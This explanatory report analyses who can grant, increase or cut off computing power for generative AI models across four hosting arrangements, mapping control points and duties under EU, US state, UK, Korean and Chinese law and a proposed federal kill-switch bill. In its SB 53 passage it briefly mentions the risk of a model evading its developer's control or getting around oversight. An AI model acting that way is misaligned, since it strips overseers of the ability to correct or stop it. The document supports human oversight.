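# Who Must Authorise Computing Power for Generative AI Models, by Hosting Arrangement

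## Computing power, hosting arrangements and what authorisation means

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material in answer to a request. Each answer takes a great deal of arithmetic with the model's parameters, or "weights", which are stored as a very large file of numbers. "Compute" means the processors, memory, machine time and electricity needed for that arithmetic. Paying for compute, operating the machines that supply it and being able to switch them off are separate roles. One person may hold all three where a small firm runs a small model on one computer. In most commercial uses, people at different companies hold them, so a rule such as "the head of IT must authorise the model's compute" can bind someone who is unable to switch the machines off.

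A developer trains a model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do. A deployer uses a model in its own work or product, as a bank does when it builds one into its customer service. The host operates the machines the model runs on, and may be the developer, the deployer or an outside company. Laws define some of these roles slightly differently, but these plain meanings are enough to identify who controls the machines.

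### What a model uses compute for

Training sets a model's parameters by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting the numbers. Inference uses the trained model to produce outputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. The total was about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of that year, enough for some 1.5 million average American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. At all three developers Epoch AI compared, OpenAI and the Chinese firms Z.ai and MiniMax, the final training run, which produces the model the public gets, was only a small part of the research and training share. An approval procedure that covers only "the training run" would therefore miss most of what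 such a developer spends on computing.

A training run ends, but inference needs computing power for as long as anyone uses the model, because of how a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of the energy that long prompts consume, describes two phases. In the first, "prefill", the machine processes the entire prompt at once and builds a cache, a working record of how the tokens relate to each other. In the second, "decode", it generates the answer one token at a time, in order, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

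*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the chips involved, explains that each decode step also requires fetching the weights from memory again, because the machine uses them once per step. Most of the work runs on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used to thank a chatbot, found that the GPU used by far the most energy at every stage and was busy for longer during the token-by-token phase.

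If someone takes away a model's processor, the model stops immediately, even in the middle of an answer. The file of weights survives, however, and anyone who has a copy and can find other machines can start the model again.

How much compute somebody has to grant depends on the model's size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download), has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least 11 of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds about 123 gigabytes of cache for a prompt of the maximum length. That raises the total to 12 GPUs, which cost about $300,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding servers. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces the minimum to eight GPUs and $200,000. A purchase of that size goes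 through a budget holder. By contrast, a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, runs on a personal computer. The computer's owner has already granted the compute, probably without thinking of it that way.

### Four hosting arrangements

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hosting. Local hosting means running a model on one's own hardware. Self-hosting covers both local hosting and renting cloud machines. In managed hosting, another organisation takes on the infrastructure and its costs. These categories suit their question of who can afford to use a model, but two of them are too broad for the question of who can grant or cut off compute. The owner of a rented machine can withdraw it, so "self-hosting" is better reserved for machines that an organisation controls itself. Managed hosting also needs to be split by whether the developer or somebody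 else runs the model, which makes four arrangements in total.

**The developer runs the model and sells access.** The customer sends requests over the internet and typically pays per token. When Solaiman and colleagues compared models, OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way and carried the costs of storage, hosting and maintenance. The customer can approve an amount of spending or a number of tokens, but the developer decides how many machines to use. The developer can also slow the customer's requests or block the customer.

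**An outside company runs it as a managed model service.** For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, operates the machines and software that run Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. The developer's position is weaker than in its own service because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it may lack operational control over the compute and be unable to move it to research. Who controls the compute cannot be inferred from who pays for it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays for the compute behind the cloud companies' Claude services, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the machines on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models. Managed services may use machines dedicated to one customer or shared among several. On shared machines, the host cannot turn off a computer to stop one customer without also stopping the others.

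**A customer runs the model on rented machines.** The customer hires cloud computers, usually by the hour, loads a model onto them and operates it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "compute provider" for firms that supply hardware customers can use as they choose, which excludes sellers of ready-made models. Such a provider has billing records and basic data on how hard its chips are working. Heim and colleagues argue that it could probably use these to tell a large training run from inference, but it cannot see much more without access to the customer's code and data. The provider can therefore stop a machine quite easily while having only a vague idea of what the machine was running.

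**A deployer runs the model on its own machines.** It buys the GPUs, houses them and pays for the electricity. It gets stable access to an unchanging version of the model, and no outside party limits how many tokens it generates. The developer has no further say over the compute. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made this a central argument for keeping models in the cloud. A developer that has handed over a copy cannot later revoke it, while one that provides access through an interface can block a user or withdraw a capability. Shevlane was advocating cloud access, and he acknowledged the criticism that it concentrates power in developers' hands. But he is right that the developer loses control once the weights are on the deployer's own disks. After that, the decision to stop the model rests with the deployer or whoever supplies its electricity.

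### How the arrangements stack

A developer that sells access to its model often rents the computing power it uses. According to Epoch AI, "virtually all" of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. As of 2026, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX that year. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory rely less on outside providers, but they depend on their parent companies to allocate them a share of a much larger fleet of hardware.

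A service's name does not reliably show who hosts the model. Besides Bedrock, AWS customers can buy Claude Platform on AWS through the same account. Anthropic operates that service, and AWS supplies only the sign-in, access control and billing. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic always operates the Claude service in Foundry, Microsoft's model marketplace, but that some deployments run on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and others on Anthropic's infrastructure. The customer chooses between them in a drop-down menu labelled "Model version". The default is Azure if the model is available in both places, so an engineer who accepts the default settings can decide whose machines will run the model without realising it.

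### Granting, increasing and withdrawing

An authorisation here means a decision, traceable to an accountable person, that allows a model to use a stated amount of compute. A password that can start machines is not an authorisation, because it lets its holder use compute whether or not anybody decided that they should. A busy model may answer thousands of requests a minute, too many for anyone to approve individually, so most authorisation of inference has to be a standing approval, meaning permission given in advance for any use below a set limit. Software then enforces the limit as a quota.

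The unit for the "stated amount" depends on who is counting. A customer of a model service counts tokens, a tenant counts machine-hours and the operator of a building counts kilowatts, and these do not convert at a fixed rate. Reading a long prompt loads the chip differently from writing a long answer, and with very long prompts the cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights, or more, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out. A ceiling on tokens therefore limits compute only roughly.

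"Authorising compute" can also refer to any of three decisions: granting a model its first allotment, increasing it later, or withdrawing some or all of it. Increases are often made because demand has grown and users are waiting, and withdrawals may be made within minutes and on poor information. Organisations tend to write down the first decision because it comes with a purchase order.

Different parties may control the grant, increase and withdrawal of computing power. For example, a hospital might use Claude through Foundry, hosted on Azure. A hospital administrator makes the grant by creating a deployment of the model and assigning colleagues a role that lets them call it. When traffic exceeds the rate limit, the service returns an error, and Anthropic tells customers to consider requesting a higher limit through the Azure portal or Azure support. As far as the hospital can see, Microsoft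 decides on the increase. Anthropic retires older models on its own schedule, which Foundry follows, and the hospital loses each model on its retirement date. This withdrawal is slow and announced, but neither the hospital nor Microsoft decides on it.

The hospital could delete its deployment at any time. A model runs only while every layer beneath it supplies its part, so withdrawing any one layer stops the model, but only for whatever depends on that layer. If the hospital deleted its deployment, Claude would continue to run for everyone else.

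Companies that lease data centres to AI developers can withdraw the computing power, a risk that end customers rarely consider. In May 2026 Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

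The terms that later became public are commercial. SpaceX disclosed that month, in a securities filing quoted by Willison (2026), that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The parties had amended the agreements by October. According to Anthropic's own filing, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither side can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, and cancelling after those dates requires 90 days' notice. That is too slow for an emergency. If SpaceX can reclaim the machines faster, it must be under a provision that is not in the published terms.

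### The control points

A control point is a place where someone can grant compute or cut it off. Going down from the user to the electricity supply, there are six:

1. **User access:** the account, role or key through which a person or program reaches the model; closing it stops that user alone.
2. **Model service:** the software that accepts requests and passes them to the model; stopping it ends the answers for everyone who uses that service, though the machines stay on.
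3. **Quota or scheduler:** the limit on what an account may use, or the program that assigns jobs to machines; lowering the limit shrinks a workload or keeps it from growing.
4. **Machine:** the physical or virtual computer; shutting it down stops everything that runs on it.
5. **Rack power:** the electricity to one cabinet of machines, through a circuit breaker or a switchable power strip; cutting it stops the whole cabinet.
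6. **Site power:** the supply to the entire data centre; cutting it stops every tenant's work, once any batteries and generators are off too.

Cuts near the top are selective but depend on software working as intended, while those near the bottom depend on it less and stop more unrelated work. The hosting arrangement determines how far down an organisation can make cuts. A customer of a model service controls its own users' access and can ask for changes to its quota. A tenant on rented machines can also stop the model service, which it runs itself, and shut down the machines it has hired. The company that houses the chips and provides their power and cooling controls the rack and the site. Heim and colleagues have this position in mind when they describe compute providers as able to restrict a customer's compute. A deployer with its own machines in its own building controls all six points.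 If it keeps those machines in a rented hall, the landlord controls the site power and perhaps the breakers on the racks.

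## Duties in current law and whom they bind

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York, South Korea or China requires a human to authorise the compute that a model uses. The closest duties concern human oversight, the means to stop a system, the security of machines and the reporting of incidents. Almost all of them bind whoever trained or uses the model, so few apply to a company that only runs the machines.

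The EU requires permission for one use of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an article of the EU's AI Act, police who use a biometric identification system to search recordings for a particular suspect must, with some exceptions, ask a judge or an administrative authority to authorise it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. Authorisation of computing power could work in much the same way, with an identified approver, a time limit and a consequence for refusal. But the authorisation in Article 26 covers only the search and doesn't limit how much computing power the police use for it.

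### Oversight and the "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in stages and splits most duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the definition of a deployer, which is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither definition depends on who owns the machines, so a bank that runs a chatbot is a deployer whether it uses Microsoft's computers or GPUs it has bought.

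The Act also distinguishes a model from a system, the finished tool built around it. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and AI in the products they cover may also be high-risk. A chatbot that drafts marketing copy falls outside both annexes.

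Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

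A provider can meet this requirement without shutting off the compute. If a recruitment tool has a switch that stops it sending applications to the model, the tool halts while the GPUs keep serving other customers. Cutting power to the rack would stop the tool more reliably, but it may fit the wording less well, because an AI agent interrupted halfway through rewriting a set of records has halted but may not be in a safe state.

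Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". Of these, authority matters most for compute. A night-shift operator who can see a system misbehaving but needs a director's approval to stop it arguably lacks that authority. The Act doesn't specify a job title and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It can suspend use in any hosting arrangement by ceasing to send requests. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The host is not on that list, although on a managed model service it may be the only party able to turn the machines off. Deployers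 must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but an outside host may hold some of the system's logs.

None of these high-risk duties, including the requirement for a stop button, applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

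### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hospital that uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry is in the EU. While its staff use the general-purpose assistant to draft letters, the hospital is the deployer of a system that is not high-risk. If it uses the same assistant to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, which is an Annex III use, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, it will have to design the oversight and the stop function itself. It controls none of the machines, so any stop function it builds has to work on its own software.

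The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 may also bind some hosts. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tools, services or components "used or integrated" in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A managed model service easily fits that description. Bare machine rental is a harder case, because a rented server is not obviously part of the system that runs on it. Even where the rule applies, it does not specifically require the host to hand over a power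 switch.

### Very large models

The rules for general-purpose models relate more directly to compute because they use it as a measure. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules have applied since August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

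The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that developers allocate compute before a large training run begins, so they can estimate the total then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should still monitor their actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life.

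Approving a compute budget can therefore start the notification deadline. If executives approve a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, the company knows from that day that the model will cross the threshold and must notify the Commission by 15 March. This is the only point at which EU law attaches a consequence to granting compute. The consequence is weak, since the Commission does not approve or refuse the run and the company may let anyone make the decision. Because the threshold counts training compute, a developer could also use ten times as many machines to answer customers' requests without notifying anybody.

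*Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber threats. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives examples of such protection, including securing servers and weights and controlling physical access. These measures overlap with control of compute because they determine who can access the machines, but their purpose is to prevent theft, leaks and attacks. If an engineer with a valid login started 5,000 GPUs without anyone's approval, the provider would not obviously be in breach of Article 55.

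The duty covers the model's infrastructure whether or not the provider owns it. A developer that rents its hardware can protect it only as far as its contracts with cloud companies allow. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) noted that the incident reports that article requires for high-risk systems are separate from those required under Article 55. A single failure could require both reports, each from a different company.

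These duties can apply even to a model kept in-house. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

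### Modifying a model: the one-third threshold

A company that further trains someone else's model may become the provider of the modified model. The Act contains no test for when this happens, but the Commission's guidelines propose that the company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the proposed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

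If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable rate for training, would take almost 800 years to reach it, and a thousand of them would take about nine and a half months. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model with a modest amount of extra training, uses far less compute, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify. The fallback threshold for smaller models, a third of 10^23 FLOP, is far easier to reach, and the same thousand GPUs would pass it in about 23 hours.

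The threshold is only indicative. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not settle whether several small modifications are counted together. The law firm sensibly advises modifiers to keep track in case they are. Whoever approves compute for fine-tuning needs a running total of the compute used to modify each model, because each request may look small on its own.

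If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. Below the threshold, in Orrick's reading, responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. This puts developers of open-weight models in an uncomfortable position, because they may never hear of the modification.

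The hosting arrangement can affect who counts as the modifier. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases. The developer might therefore count as the modifier when a customer orders a fine-tuning run through the interface, while the customer might count as the modifier if it runs the same job on rented machines.

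### What is left for a data-centre operator

A company that supplies only space, electricity and machines is neither the provider nor the deployer of the models its customers run. In a comparable case in the Commission's guidelines, one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another hosts, and the developer is the provider. Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025) likewise finds no provider or deployer obligation specific to data centres.

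Operators do have duties for AI they use themselves. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and its recitals mention systems that monitor water pressure or fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Before the Omnibus narrowed the definition, Osborne Clarke suggested that systems controlling temperature and access might also count, but not those that monitor power consumption. A safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and a system meant solely for efficiency, automation or performance does not qualify. An AI that adjusts cooling to save electricity is therefore excluded, but one meant to prevent a fire may qualify.

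The other way the Act affects the operator is through its customers. Osborne Clarke notes that a failure in a high-risk system may call for an immediate response, such as stopping it or launching a backup copy, and expects customers to want contracts that support this. The operator's duty to help would then come from the contract, because no article of the AI Act obliges it to switch off a rack at a customer's request.

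### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and binds "frontier developers". The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

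Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a model evading the control of its developer or user in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and describe how the developer reviews its safeguards as part of deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal-use risk, normally every three months.

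SB 53 thus presupposes that somebody decides on extensive internal use, but it does not require that person to be named or to approve an amount of compute. A developer can still bind itself, because it must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework requires a particular executive to approve all training runs above a certain size, ignoring that rule would breach the statute. This is the easiest way to turn a private rule about compute into a legal duty in California, though a developer that prefers flexibility has good reason to leave such a rule out.

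SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report a critical safety incident involving one of their models within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 dropped the full-shutdown requirement of its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047.

A host that trained no models is not a frontier developer and has none of these duties, even if every machine is in California. Some cloud companies also train their own models. If one of those models passes the threshold, the company has these duties for that model but not for its customers' models.

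New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025. The New York State Senate publishes the text of the second version, which repealed and replaced the original article. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), Hochul signed the second version on 27 March 2026, and it is closer to California's law, with some marked differences.

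New York's law sets a different reporting deadline, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives as 72 hours for critical safety incidents. Large developers must also register with the state, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's definitions again depend on having trained the model, so a developer remains covered if it keeps its model in-house, but a company that only hosts models is not covered.

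This leaves a gap in incident reporting when somebody else runs the model. Hochul said in her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer may describe the limits of its own knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. This is reasonable, since a developer cannot see what happens on a deployer's own machines. But the deployer and the host, who can see it, must report only if they are frontier developers themselves.

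Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), but the law now taking effect does not contain one. Illinois has enacted a frontier-AI law, SB 315, that starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

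### Choosing machines under data-protection law

UK data-protection law divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which acts only on the controller's instructions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, said in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that a processor may still make day-to-day operational decisions, such as those about the specific hardware and the "computational resources required".

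A host can therefore decide how many GPUs a customer's workload needs, and move the workload between buildings, without becoming responsible for its purpose. The same distinction would be useful for authorising compute. The deployer would authorise a purpose and a maximum amount of compute, and the host would choose the machines within that limit.

The ICO thinks developers that host their own closed models will often be joint controllers with the deployer, because their earlier decisions about training data, architecture and safeguards largely determine what happens when the model runs. Technology companies objected that they were only processors at that stage. After considering 16 responses, the ICO kept its position in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* and added that a contract cannot override the facts about who has control. By contrast, someone who adapts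 an open model on their own computers for their own purposes is likely to be a separate controller.

The comparison is limited because these rules concern personal data, and a deployer can be a controller, fully responsible for the purpose of the processing, without being able to turn off any machine. It is still worth borrowing the regulator's method of establishing who can actually take each decision before looking at what the contract provides.

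### Montana, South Korea and China

By contrast, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the state's power to restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources. A restriction that infringes fundamental rights to property or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A state rule requiring every business to get an official's permission before running a model would probably be hard to justify under that test. These limits apply to the government, so a Montana employer may still refuse compute to its staff. The Act cannot override federal law. It also requires deployers whose AI controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

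South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and lending. The duty binds companies that develop such AI or use it to provide products and services. As in the EU, the duty depends on the company's role and the use of the system, and it does not extend to approving machine time.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services focus on withdrawing content and access. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must take steps that can include restricting, suspending or ending that user's access. The Measures cover companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through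 a programming interface, and exempt those that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Because these duties control access and output, a provider can comply without shutting down any GPUs.

### Duties by hosting arrangement

| Duty | Who is bound | What the hosting arrangement changes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design in human oversight and a stop function (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system | On a model service, the stop may reach only the provider's own software; on its own machines, it can reach the power supply | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
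| Assign people with authority; suspend risky use (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Any deployer can stop sending requests; an outside host may hold the logs and the power switch | Same dates |
| Agree in writing on access and assistance (AI Act, Article 25) | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Covers a managed model service; unclear for bare machine rental | Same dates |
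| Notify the Commission of training above 10^25 FLOP | Provider of the model, including a modifier that becomes the provider | Counts training compute wherever the machines are | 2 August 2025 |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure; report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 55) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Direct control on the developer's own machines; through contracts on rented ones | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
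| Report critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Frontier developer | None; a host that trained nothing is not bound | 1 January 2026 |
| Report critical safety incidents (RAISE Act) | Frontier developer | None for the duty, but the developer may know little about a model that others modify and run | 1 January 2027 |
| Process personal data only on instructions (UK data-protection law) | Processor, often the host | The host may choose hardware and computing resources; a developer hosting its own closed model may be a joint controller | In force |
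| Provide for human supervision (South Korea) | Developers of high-impact AI and companies that use it in products or services | The duty follows the company's role, not ownership of the machines | January 2026 |
| Stop illegal output; act against users who break the law (China) | Provider of a public generative AI service | Applies at the service and user account, whoever owns the machines | August 2023 |

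## Proposed shutdown and compute laws applied to each arrangement

Lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento have proposed rules that deal with compute more directly than current laws do. Most of the proposals concern withdrawal, and would either require companies to be able to stop a model or let an official order them to stop it. A Californian bill, SB 27, would also limit how much compute the largest developers may give to their own research. None of these was law in early December 2026.

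### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a short U.S. House bill about turning models off. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its text is dated 13 July. It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

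Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each "covered entity" to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference;
2. terminate users' access to the model;
3. suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking a serious incident or a breach of the law or the terms of service;
4. shut the model down.

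The bill does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference. A company could stop inference by refusing new requests while the weights stay loaded on running machines, so a shutdown presumably goes further. None of the four capabilities mentions training.

A separate clause deals with partial withdrawal. When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses matched to the severity and urgency of the risk. One response is throttling the model's "compute allocation", for example by cutting a service from 1,000 GPUs to 200, which would leave it running with longer queues. Others are slowing inference, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

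Because the bill uses the word "consider", the Secretary could consider a compute throttle and still leave it out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, overstates the text by listing throttling among the capabilities companies would be required to have.

The Secretary could also issue emergency orders after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". An order could require the company to take proportionate action, which may include using any of the four capabilities. That list is not exhaustive, so an order to cut compute would probably be lawful too. The company would have to preserve the model's telemetry (the automatic records of its operation) and its weights, so cutting compute would not destroy the model. It would also have to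 notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency-order provisions. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model, the minimum for coverage, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty could exceed that revenue. A company that corrected a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not count as having violated the law.

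### Five companies under the bill

Lieu's office describes the bill as binding developers, but the definition of a covered entity never mentions developing or training a model. It requires an organisation to meet three conditions:

- it operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism;
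- together with its affiliates, it derived at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The technology must be an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US market price of cloud computing. Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on that price. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, according to Meta's model card. That training would cost $123 million at $4 per GPU-hour, which is above the threshold, but $77 million at $2.50, which is below it.

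The Secretary would determine the price, but the text does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current one, or whether "developed" includes the experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's comparison of developers suggests that those experiments could add a great deal to the total.

The table applies the three conditions to five invented companies, assuming that each company's model passes the $100 million test.

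| Company | Operates the model? | Offers it to third parties? | Earns $500 million from it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that sells access to its own model for $2 billion a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| A cloud company that earns $600 million from serving a model it did not train | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the full price counts | Covered |
| A cloud company that earns $10 billion from renting out machines | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable | Outside |
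| A publisher of open weights that runs nothing | No | By download only | No | Outside |
| A bank that runs a model for its own staff | Yes | No | No | Outside |

**The developer** would be a covered entity even if it rented every machine, because it can operate a model without owning the hardware. The revenue condition is less clear, because "such technology" could mean a single model or all of the developer's models. If it means a single model, the bill would not cover a developer earning $300 million from each of two models. A model released in January 2027 would also have no revenue from the previous year, so its developer would have no obligations for it until 2028, however many people used it. Counting all of a developer's models together would avoid both results and seems closer to the purpose of the bill. On either reading, the bill would probably not cover a model that the developer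 runs only for its own staff, because no third party has access to it.

**The cloud company with a managed model service** qualifies under the bill's text as an "operator", although the press release's term "developer" suggests it would be exempt because it trained nothing. It is also the company best placed to stop the machines. The dispute would be over how to count its revenue. Suppose customers pay the cloud company $600 million and it passes $450 million to the developer. If it accounts for the sale as its own, its gross revenue is $600 million. If it accounts for itself as the developer's sales agent, it may record only the $150 million it keeps. The bill does not specify which treatment applies.

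A developer that licensed its model to this cloud company but ran no copies itself would probably not "operate" it. But large developers usually sell access directly as well, so both companies could be covered entities for the same model. An order to the developer would not necessarily stop the cloud company's copies, because the bill requires the capability to stop inference of a technology "of such covered entity", and that phrase may not cover a copy on a partner's machines. The Secretary would be wise to send the order to both companies.

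**The cloud company that only rents out machines** is probably not covered by the bill, although it can switch off hardware that its customers cannot physically reach. The customers use the machines to run models, so they are most naturally read as the operators. The bill's definition of an AI system does include hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, and a server with a model loaded on it could be a "system that incorporates such technology". Even then, the company is offering a machine to a customer who supplied the model.

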